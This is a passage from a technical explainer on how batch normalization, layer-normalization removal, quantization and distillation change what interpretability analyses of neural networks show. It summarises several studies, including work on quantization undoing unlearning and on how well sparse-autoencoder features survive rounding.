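Recomputing the statistics can correct a wrong constant, but no constant can replace information the network was getting from the other examples in its batch. Rivoir, Funke and Speidel (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Batch Normalization for End-to-End Video Learning*, describe how a network can get such information when it predicts from video of an operation how soon the surgeon will use an instrument. The batch is a series of consecutive frames, so it includes what happens after the earlier ones.

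Suppose one unit outputs 1 when the instrument is visible and 0 otherwise. In a batch of four frames where the instrument appears only in the last, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the unit's output in each of the three earlier frames normalizes to −0.58. If the instrument never appears, all four frames get 0. Later layers can predict from an earlier frame that the instrument will appear by checking whether this unit is negative. With stored averages, every frame without the instrument gets the same value, so the prediction fails.

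Rivoir and colleagues call this cheating. The network only has to learn to recognize the instrument, not anticipate it. The detector survives deployment, since the unit still responds when the instrument is in view. Ablating it in training mode would worsen the predictions for earlier frames, and a researcher could correctly conclude that the network relies on the detector for those predictions. In the deployed network, the detector can no longer affect predictions for earlier frames.

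A large drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network cheats by using future frames, because neighbouring frames also give poor estimates of the overall averages. Those poor estimates can explain the drop that Rivoir and colleagues found on the separate task of naming the current phase of an operation. Accuracy with batch normalization was 89.6% when each batch held four clips of 16 frames, and 59.7% when it held one clip of 64. With group normalization, which uses only one example at a time, accuracy was 87.9% and 89.3% in the same two settings.

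Wu and Johnson give a clearer case with Mask R-CNN, which finds objects by classifying hundreds of regions of an image. These regions form a batch, so the deployed network can compute batch statistics even from a single image. When each training batch held regions from only one image, the network scored 41.5 on average precision (higher is better) with batch statistics and 30.7 with stored averages. With regions from two images per batch, the scores were 41.3 and 40.1. Wu and Johnson attribute the large gap with one-image batches to overfitting to patterns within the batch. This network can keep using batch statistics at deployment, and the structure that depends on them then keeps working.

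### Removing layer normalization on purpose

Most language models use layer normalization, or a variant without the mean subtraction, instead of batch normalization. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the entries of a single token's activation vector:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here γ and β are the learned scale and shift. The operation runs identically in training and use. Researchers still remove it because it complicates the analysis of circuits.

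In use, batch normalization is a fixed linear map, so software can merge it into the neighbouring weights. Software can also merge all of layer normalization except the division by σ, which depends on all the components that have written to the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes that this division makes the strength of a path through several layers uncertain at every step. For example, if the scale varies by 10% either way at each of two steps, the path's strength can be anywhere from 81% to 121% of its nominal value.

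Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced LayerNorm's standard deviation, σ, with a constant, its average over some sample text. Doing this everywhere at once broke GPT-2 small beyond repair, so Heimersheim replaced one normalization at a time, fine-tuning in between, and at first used a separate constant for the first token, whose activations are unusually large. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one processor. The final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalization.

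Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that keeps σ similar across tokens, and fine-tuned for 300 to 800 steps. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead fade out all the chosen layers together with a gate g that falls from 1 to 0. In the version without mean subtraction, each layer computes

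g · γ · x/r + (1 − g) · k · γ′ · x

where r is the root mean square of x, k is a constant, and γ′ is a second learned scale. The table gives losses on OpenWebText, the text used for fine-tuning.

| GPT-2 size | Normalization kept | Removed one at a time | Faded out, final layer kept | All faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
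| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The average increase in loss is small, but Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning doesn't remove it. Averages on familiar text can also miss rare failures. On the Pile, a more varied collection, their XL model had a loss of 130.2, compared with 2.5 for the fine-tuned original, because it was wildly overconfident on a few sequences.

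Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final normalization layer is the hardest to remove. Suppose the right token has a score of 2 and its only rival has a score of 0, which gives the right token a probability of 0.88. Doubling both scores raises this to 0.98, even though the model has learned nothing new. The final normalization layer prevents such gains because it cancels changes in the overall size of the activations. Without it, training can lower the loss by making the scores larger, unless a penalty keeps their size steady.

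Some circuit analyses become exact without normalization. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect on a token's score by treating the final σ as fixed. These estimates differed from the true direct effects by 49% on average in GPT-2 small and by 0% in the model without normalization. The part of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to rescaling should disappear too. However, the attribution is exact only if the final normalization layer is removed, so it would not be exact in Kanavalau and colleagues' more stable version, which keeps that layer.

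Baroni and colleagues found that removing layer normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate on 480 indirect-object prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an activation, and many researchers had blamed its errors on layer normalization. The attention and MLP blocks are still nonlinear without it, so effects that pass through them are no easier to estimate.

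Removing normalization also changes what the model computes. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which adjust how certain the output is through the final normalization. Baroni and colleagues found the same three neurons in the original model and in the one without normalization. Ablating them increased the original's loss but had no effect on the model without normalization, so the neurons are still there but unused. In that model, the first token's activations were also no longer unusually large, and the share of attention heads that focus heavily on that token fell from 55% to 45%. An analysis of the altered model would wrongly describe a circuit that involves either mechanism, and Heimersheim says nobody knows how well findings transfer to the original in general.

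*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) avoids the question of transfer by making claims only about the altered model. Somani removed all 25 normalization layers from a GPT-2-sized model with a sparser form of attention, which raised its loss by 0.0087. The scores are then a linear function of the final activations, so one can prove how much those activations can change without changing the answer. If the right answer's score exceeds a rival's by m, and the absolute differences between their output weights sum to d, then changing each activation by less than m/d cannot reverse their order.

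Somani then replaced an attention head with a short program, adjusted its output weights, and proved that a circuit with three connections closes quotations correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. Removing normalization made this proof possible, but the proof doesn't show that the model depends on the circuit alone. The model had another way to do the task, since before the replacement it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly when Somani ablated the two heads first selected for the circuit.

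## Quantization, the rounding of weights for deployment

Quantization changes the weights themselves, unlike the switch to stored averages in batch normalization. Developers store each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the network uses less memory and runs faster. An analysis of the original network applies to the rounded one only if rounding preserves the relevant structure.

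### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, lays a grid of equal steps over the range of a group of weights and moves every weight to the nearest grid point:

q(w) = s · round(w/s), with s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits and s is the step. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, four bits give a step of 0.1 and 15 grid points from −0.7 to 0.7, so a weight of 0.52 becomes 0.5. With eight bits the step is about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.518. No weight moves by more than half a step. But the largest weight sets the step for its whole group, so one outlier makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to reduce the resulting error.

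Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a network that was trained without rounding. Quantization-aware training uses rounded weights in the forward pass during training, so the network can adapt to them.

### Analysing the wrong copy

Gradient descent can't train rounded weights directly. A tiny change in w usually leaves q(w) where it was, so the true slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which treats that slope as 1. The software keeps a full-precision copy of every weight, rounds it for the forward pass, and applies the gradient for the rounded weight to the copy:

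w ← w − η · ∂L/∂q(w)

Small updates can then add up in the copy until the rounded value changes. At deployment the developer keeps the rounded weights.

The deployed network's weights are rounded too, so rounding is not a training-only constraint. The analysed weights differ from the deployed ones only if a researcher studies the full-precision copies, which *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022) describes as mere proxies for the optimization.

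Training never tests the full-precision copies of the weights, and they can perform much worse than the rounded weights. In *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025) trained the image network ResNet-18 with 3-bit weights to sort small photographs into ten classes. The rounded network was right 85.7% of the time, but the full-precision copies scored only 16.9%, not far above guessing. With 4-bit weights, the two were equally accurate, at about 88%. A small vision transformer with 3-bit weights scored 88.1% with the rounded weights and 86.9% with the copies.

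Wenshøj and colleagues give an example with one weight that helps explain why more exact weights do worse. The output is q(w)x, where q(w) is the rounded weight. The input is 1, the target is 0.75, and the nearest grid points are 0 and 1. The gradient for the copy w is q(w) − 0.75. When the copy is below 0.5, it rounds to 0, so the gradient is −0.75 and pushes the copy up. When the copy is above 0.5, it rounds to 1, so the gradient is 0.25 and pushes the copy back down.

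The copy therefore keeps crossing 0.5, and the rounded weight keeps switching between 0 and 1. Steps upward are three times as large as steps downward, so the rounded weight spends about three updates at 1 for each one at 0 and averages 0.75, the target. When training stops, the deployed weight is either 0 or 1, but the copy is still near 0.5, about as far from the deployed weight as rounding allows.

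### The costs and benefits of oscillation

Nagel and colleagues found the same oscillation in MobileNetV2, a compact image network. Even after training seemed to have converged, a large share of the copies lay right at the boundary between two grid points.

Weights that jump from one update to the next also shift their layers' outputs, which corrupts the averages that batch normalization stores for use after training. Recomputing those averages raised the accuracy of a 3-bit MobileNetV2 from 65.0% to 69.5% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, but made almost no difference to ResNet-18. MobileNetV2 is more affected because some of its layers have very few weights per output, so the jumps don't average out.

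The final position of an oscillating weight also depends partly on when training stopped. Nagel and colleagues randomly resampled each of these weights from its two values, with probabilities proportional to the time it had spent at each. The resulting networks had about the same training loss as the original on average, and the best of them was slightly more accurate. Freezing the weights that oscillated during training raised accuracy further, to 70.3%. Two networks that stop training a few updates apart may differ in many of their rounded weights without a clear difference in loss. This is a good reason to analyse the exact file that the developer deploys.

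Wenshøj and colleagues argue that oscillation is also what makes quantization-aware training work. In a linear model with one weight, the gradient splits into two parts:

(q(w)x − y)x = (wx − y)x + x²(q(w) − w)

The first part is the ordinary gradient for the unrounded weight. The second pushes that weight away from its grid point and towards the edge, which causes the oscillation. One experiment tested whether this push alone is enough, by training networks with unrounded weights and a penalty that has the same effect.

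A ResNet-18 trained with the penalty reached 84.9% accuracy after its weights were rounded to 3 bits, close to quantization-aware training and far above the 10.3% of a normally trained network rounded the same way. It scored 87.9% without rounding, so here the full-precision network also works. The penalty was much less effective when each weight could take only three values, reaching 44.6% against 77.0% for quantization-aware training. All the experiments used the same set of small photographs.

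The two papers partly agree. Wenshøj and colleagues point out that Nagel and colleagues had also noticed that suppressing oscillation too early in training can hurt. Oscillation may well help a network find weights that tolerate rounding but hinder it after that.

### Whether features survive rounding

Accuracy doesn't show whether the rounded network still represents the input in the same way. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested this on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, Duan used an existing sparse autoencoder, which other researchers had fitted to the full-precision activations of one layer, without changing it. The original and rounded models processed the same tokens, 200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma, and the autoencoder converted both sets of activations into features.

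This gives two lists of activations for every feature, one from each model. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation between its two lists was above 0.9, as degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if it was below 0.5. The counts include only features active on more than one token in a thousand in the original model. In the table, a positive change in perplexity means worse predictions, and each pair of percentages leaves out the degraded features.

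| Bits | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0.0% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0.0% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0.0% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

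With 7-bit weights, Gemma predicted text better than the original, as measured by perplexity, although 18.7% of its active features had degraded. Duan found this improvement in all five random samples of text. At 6 bits, only about half of the features survived, while perplexity rose by 4.0% when the model read text in short blocks and fell by 3.5% when it had a longer context. A developer who chose the number of bits by perplexity alone would have had no warning of the damage to the features.

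Down to 6 bits, rounding mostly blurs features and destroys hardly any. The share of features that count as surviving depends on the correlation threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% at a threshold of 0.8, 62% at 0.9 and 44% at 0.95. A correlation of 0.8 may be enough to see roughly when a topic comes up, but it could be a serious problem for a monitor that raises an alarm at an exact activation level. Correlation also ignores scale. If rounding halved a feature's activation on every token, the correlation would still be 1, but the alarm might never go off.

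Duan predicted which features would survive 6-bit rounding from how often they were active in the original model, their average and peak activation, and how concentrated their activity was. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, the prediction ranked the survivor higher 97% of the time on Gemma and 92% on Pythia. Peak activation was the best single predictor. On Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter for peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This makes sense if rounding adds background noise that drowns out weak signals. Rarely active features were no more fragile than common ones after controlling for activation strength, which is encouraging for monitoring rare behaviours.

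For comparison, Duan pruned the smallest weights until perplexity was about the same as at 6 bits. Pruning affected mostly the same features as quantization. Of the features that fell below 0.9 under either method, 79% on Gemma and 86% on Pythia did so under both.

Duan tested only simple rounding, on two fairly small models, and the large rise in perplexity at 4 bits suggests that the 4-bit results are a poor guide to careful methods such as GPTQ. A frozen autoencoder also can't distinguish a feature that has vanished from one that has moved. Most importantly, the experiment measured correlation and did not intervene on any feature, so it tests whether features are present, but not whether the rounded model uses the same features to produce its answers.

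Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights from the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They then compared autoencoders trained on the unpruned models with new ones trained on the pruned models. The original autoencoders did only slightly worse on a range of measures, such as how well they rebuilt the activations and how cleanly they separated concepts.

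Gupte and colleagues' result probably differs from Duan's mainly because the two studies measured different things. Gupte and colleagues also tested pruning rather than quantization, but that probably matters less, because when Duan pruned only 16% of Gemma's weights, using a cruder method, just 39% of the features survived. Gupte and colleagues tested whether the old dictionary still described the new activations well, while Duan tested whether each feature was still active on the same tokens and equally strongly. A dictionary can still describe a model well when all the model's features have shifted a little. A researcher studying the compressed model can therefore probably reuse the old autoencoder, but earlier findings about individual features need checking again.

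### How rounding can undo an edit

Rounding can erase a change that a developer made on purpose. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, and fine-tuning for safety moves one weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the deployed weight is the same as it would have been without the fine-tuning.

Rounding can also enlarge an equally small change. Moving a weight from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses the rounding boundary at 0.55, so the rounded weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. If the weights are spread evenly over the steps, a change of 0.02 crosses a boundary for one weight in five, and the average change after rounding is still 0.02. Rounding therefore replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large ones, and a weight's starting value determines whether it receives one. When the changes are tiny compared with the step, almost no rounded weights change.

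Unlearning is especially vulnerable to this problem. It is a kind of fine-tuning that tries to make a model forget particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books, and developers keep the changes small to protect everything else the model knows. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on a language model that had memorized the Harry Potter novels. The table shows two of them. Gradient ascent makes the novels' text less probable, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as an answer to avoid. In both rows, training also penalizes changes to the model's predictions on material it should keep.

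"Copying" measures how closely the model continues a passage from the novels. "Related knowledge" measures its answers about a fan encyclopedia it was supposed to remember. Both are overlap scores out of 100.

| Model | Copying, full precision | Copying, 8-bit | Copying, 4-bit | Related knowledge, full precision | Related knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
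| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Gradient ascent cut copying to 13% of its original level, but 4-bit rounding brought the copying score back up to 75.6, about 89% of the original model's score with the same rounding. Across methods that protect other knowledge, the average rose from 21% to 83% after 4-bit rounding. The rounding methods GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results in a second test on news articles. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect.

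Rounding hardly changed the copying score of the model that had never trained on the novels, which shows that rounding doesn't create knowledge of them. The unlearned models still had most of that knowledge.

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how much the weights changed after unlearning news articles with gradient ascent. The average change was about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. With a 4-bit step of 0.268, more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before. That step was based on the full range of the weights. Software that sets a separate step for each small block rounds less coarsely, so the share of weights that round to the same value is probably lower in practice. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes routinely reporting the share of edited weights whose rounded value changes.

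Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer another explanation. They found that unlearning ends in a narrow region of parameter space, where a small shift in any direction quickly undoes the forgetting. If rounding shifts the weights by ε, the loss changes by about

gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the gradient and H describes the curvature. In a sharply curved region, even a small ε matters.

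The two explanations can both be true, but the related-knowledge scores in the table favour the first. Gradient ascent had nearly halved the original model's score, and rounding brought it back to 51.3, almost exactly the score of the rounded original. That recovery is likely if rounding returns the weights to nearly those of the rounded original, but unlikely if it only pushes them randomly out of a narrow region.

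The same arithmetic applies to any structure created by small changes to an existing model, including fine-tuning with an added vector or an inoculation prompt. A developer who rounds the model afterwards has to repeat the tests for the trait on the rounded version.

### Edits that withstand rounding

One remedy is to make larger changes to fewer parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues did this by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts with the largest gradients for the text to be forgotten. With gradient ascent, the copying score stayed at about 16 after 4-bit rounding, instead of rising to 75.6. But the score for related knowledge fell to 35.5, and one variant reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers also describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

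Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, put the whole edit into an adapter, which tolerates a higher learning rate, and merged it into the weights before rounding. With one version of NPO, the score for related knowledge fell only from 59.7 to 58.1 after 4-bit rounding, while without the adapter it fell from 60.1 to 50.2. But even without the adapter, rounding did not bring back the novels, and the copying score fell from 54.6 to 41.2. The comparison therefore shows that adapters better preserve a model's useful knowledge under rounding, but not that they prevent recovery of unlearned text.

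Mishra and Mehreen instead added a loss that is zero only when each of the model's output scores differs from the original by a minimum margin. A thousand weight changes of 0.001 can move an output by 1 without any of them crossing a rounding boundary, so, contrary to their reasoning, the margin does not require weight changes large enough to survive rounding. Their figures for news articles hardly support the better robustness they report. After 4-bit rounding, copying was 24.4 without the extra loss and between 24.2 and 37.0 in the ten settings with it.

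Wang and colleagues had more success by including rounding in training. They identify the roughly 0.1% of weights that most affect forgetting, and round the rows containing them whenever they compute the forgetting loss. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget news articles, the rounded model scored 33.0 on questions about those articles, compared with 50.9 without the method and 36.0 for a rounded model that had never seen them. On knowledge it should have kept, it scored 38.9, below the comparison model's 46.5. Here too, doing part of the training in a form close to the deployed one made the result more likely to last.

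*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low copying after 4-bit rounding as well, at 5.8 for news and 0.9 for the novels. The score for questions about the forgotten news still rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but this was below the 35.4 of a rounded model that had never seen the articles. (Another option is to distil the unlearned model into a new one.)

### The same weights in different software

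Even without quantization, identical weights can give different outputs in the software that trains a language model and the software that serves it. The order of addition alone can change the result. If a program keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Such differences sometimes change the most probable next token, as *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found with Qwen3-8B, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

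In reinforcement learning, the gradient formula assumes that the answers come from the same network that is being trained, but here they come from a slightly different one. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that rare tokens are affected most. If the error in each token's score is at most ε, the logarithm of a token's probability p changes by at most about 2ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with a 99% probability and 0.0198 for one with a 1% probability. The serving program is more likely to pick a rare token when an error has raised that token's probability, so over a long answer the errors tend to add up in one direction, which can make training collapse.

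Some remedies reduce the mismatch itself. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* makes the two programs round intermediate values in the same places. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists training in the FP16 number format and using routines whose results don't depend on how many requests the computer handles at once. Exact agreement would be the cleanest solution, but Li and colleagues warn that it would make generating answers far slower.

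Other remedies correct the gradient. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by

min(p_train / p_serve, C)

where the two probabilities come from the two programs. The cap C, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at typically 2, keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating an update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that this corrects the choice of the next token but not the text before it, which also came from the serving program. Li and colleagues avoid the worst cases by leaving out any token whose probability is less than about two millionths of the most probable token's, at the price of a small, bounded bias.

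## Distillation, the replacement of the trained network by a student

Distillation replaces the whole network, called the teacher, with a student that learns to imitate it, whereas rounding shifts each weight a little. Developers do this mainly because a smaller student takes less compute to run. The usual training does not require the student to compute in the same way as the teacher.

### What the distillation loss constrains

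Both networks produce a score (logit) z for every possible answer. The method of Hinton and colleagues divides the scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities, and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities:

pᵢ(τ) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

L = −τ² Σᵢ pᵢ(τ)^teacher · log pᵢ(τ)^student

At temperature τ = 1, scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At τ = 4 they become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A higher temperature therefore gives more weight to how the teacher ranks the less likely answers. Developers often also train the student with the ordinary loss on the correct answers.

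This loss depends only on outputs on the distillation data. In the two-weight network y = (w₁ + w₂)x, training with a penalty on w₂ produced a teacher with weights of 1 and 0, which outputs x. A student that starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and is trained to match this output ends at 0.4 and 0.6, the same weights that training without the penalty produced. The student and teacher give the same output for every input, but 60% of the student's output goes through the connection that the developer wanted to close.

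But distillation can preserve the behaviour of a masked network. If the mask stays on while the teacher generates outputs for the student, the student learns x, not the 1.3x that the teacher produces without its mask. The student still ends at 0.4 and 0.6. A structure in the teacher reaches the student only if the student can't produce the same outputs without it, or if the student's own training happens to produce it.

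### Students that fail to match their teachers

In practice, even the student's outputs often differ from the teacher's. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, 2021) gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. They measured fidelity mainly as the share of test examples on which student and teacher gave the same top answer.

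Distillation worked as expected in an easy case. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and it was right about 85% of the time. When the student was trained on enough additional images, it agreed with the teacher more than 99% of the time, so it must have copied most of the teacher's mistakes too. But when the teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a larger image network, and the task was to sort photographs into 100 classes, their agreement stayed below 80%.

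Stanton and colleagues also distilled an ensemble of five such networks into one student. With the best method of varying the training images, the student agreed with the ensemble 86% of the time. Students taught by a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble almost as much, so high agreement may largely reflect that both networks are usually right.

The main obstacle was optimization. In an experiment with the smaller ResNet-20, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. (For this test the researchers replaced batch normalization, to rule out disagreements caused by its stored averages.)

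They then started students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way or less settled on a different solution and had low agreement with the teacher. At 37.5% of the way, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not help. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights. Starting near the finished teacher may therefore do much more to preserve its solution than the distillation loss does.

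Fidelity also depends on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) compared students that learned from a teacher's outputs with students that learned from correct labels. Distillation raised accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8% with a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, but only from 74.4% to 76.5% with all of them. Larger accuracy gains came with larger increases in fidelity, although fidelity never reached 100%.

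Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. In image networks, distillation made the student's features more like the teacher's than training on labels did, especially when data were scarce. In language models, the distilled students' features were often less like the teacher's than those of students trained on ordinary text. Training a student to match a language model's outputs therefore doesn't reliably bring its internal features closer to that model's.

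Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language-model students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation helped the smallest students most, but students that agreed more with the teacher did not reliably perform better. Agreement correlated significantly with performance on only two of six sets of mathematics problems, and both correlations were negative. The researchers also found no significant link between performance and how closely the students' written reasoning matched the teacher's wording. Written reasoning is an output, so even a close match would be weak evidence that student and teacher share an internal method.

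### What DistilGPT2 keeps from GPT-2

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) looked directly for the internal differences. They mainly compared GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) with DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82 million). The models had to continue a sequence of numbers hidden among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Each model's score was the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number given. GPT-2 averaged 6.12 and DistilGPT2 averaged 3.75.

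To find the circuits, they ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time, replacing their activations with averages from corrupted prompts. They kept every component whose removal lowered the score by at least 20%, then tested the connections between components in a similar way. Keeping only the circuit lowered the score by 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. Removing the circuit brought both scores slightly below zero.

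The student's circuit was much smaller. The table shows how much the score changed when Haskins and Adams ablated the main heads.

| Role of the head | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items earlier in the sequence | −27.8% | no such head found |
| Detects the numbers | −33.2% | −87.7% |
| Moves the numbers to the final position | −41.6% | −72.8% |
| Computes the next number | −34.9% | −77.6% |

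The name of the first role may be misleading, since linear probes suggest that the head mainly encodes the previous number. DistilBERT, the distilled version of BERT, also lacked such a head, although BERT had one.

Other functions merged or disappeared. Two of GPT-2's MLPs that help compute the next number resembled a single MLP in the student. Another MLP in the teacher pushed the answer towards the last number given, which is the wrong answer, and had no clear counterpart in the student. The head that computes the next number also became more specialized. The last number given was among the five tokens this head favoured most for 59% of prompts in the teacher, compared with 4% in the student.

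Haskins and Adams conclude that students rely more heavily on fewer components, which makes them fragile. Part of the difference in the table comes from the student's lower starting score. Ablating the head that moves the numbers lowers the teacher's score by about 2.5 points and the student's by about 2.7, but that is about 41% of the teacher's 6.12 and 72% of the student's 3.75. The difference is clearer for the heads that detect numbers, where ablation lowers the score by about 2.0 points in the teacher and 3.3 in the student.

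The researchers also ablated every head and MLP, one at a time, and averaged the effects. The average drop was 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2, 6.3% and 16.9% in the BERT teacher and student, and 0.8% and 2.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and a 4-billion-parameter student. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so the average should double if the components' effects add up. It rose 2.6- to 4-fold. The smaller number of layers therefore doesn't fully explain the students' greater dependence on single components, but the unexplained part is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

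These pairs probably understate how much a student trained from scratch can differ from its teacher. Developers made the Llama student by removing half of the teacher's layers and training what remained, so it inherited most of its structure. DistilGPT2 probably started from its teacher's weights too. Its MLP activations point in directions close to the teacher's, which would be very unlikely if the two networks had started from unrelated random weights.

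### An alignment score for teacher and student

Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams propose a score. They first give each component an influence I, which is the drop in performance after its ablation divided by the largest such drop in that network. They then match each teacher component to the student component with the most similar activations. If S is that similarity and M is the set of matched pairs, the score is

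A = (1/|M|) Σ S · (1 − |I_teacher − I_student|)

For example, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On the number task, the Llama pair scored 0.98, the GPT-2 pair 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89. The order stayed the same when the researchers changed how they matched components and scaled influences. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77.

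But components that don't affect the task can dominate the average. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs. Suppose 150 of them have no influence on the task and closely resemble student components that also have none, with S = 0.95, while the other six affect the task and have no counterpart in the student. The score would still be 150 × 0.95/156, or 0.91. The GPT-2 pair scored 0.92 on indirect object identification, a task that DistilGPT2 can't do. A high score therefore doesn't show that the student has the teacher's circuit, although a low score is a useful warning.

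A teacher and student can also use similar activations differently. In the BERT pair, the last MLPs had a similarity of 0.93, but ablating the last MLP cut performance on the number task by 77% in the teacher and 5% in the student.

### Adding the teacher's circuit to the loss

The obvious remedy is to train the student on the teacher's activations as well as its outputs, as Gao and colleagues did with their bridges between sparse and dense models. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) applies this to selected attention heads, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and models with 1 or 3 billion parameters as students. The two tasks are remembering which object is in which box and inferring what a character believes after someone has moved an object without the character seeing.

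The teacher and student have different numbers of heads, so the researchers have to decide which ones correspond. They ablate each relevant head and compare the effects on accuracy:

student head: P_student − P_student without the head

teacher head: P_student − P_teacher without the head

They pair each student head with the teacher head for which these two numbers are closest. Both formulas start from the student's normal accuracy, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, so the method pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with the most similar accuracy. For example, a student head whose removal lowers accuracy from 0.72 to 0.70 would match a teacher head whose removal lowers it from 0.85 to 0.70, although the second drop is more than seven times as large. Removing either of two heads can also lower accuracy by the same amount even if the heads have different functions,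 so Wadhwa and colleagues reasonably call the matching heuristic.

Once the pairs are fixed, training minimizes

L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

where L_task is the loss for matching the teacher's answers and the sum runs over the pairs. Only the selected student heads change, about 11 to 15% of the total. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter student. The teacher scored 0.85 on boxes and 0.76 on beliefs.

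| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Answers only, all parameters | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Answers only, selected heads | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Answers and matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |

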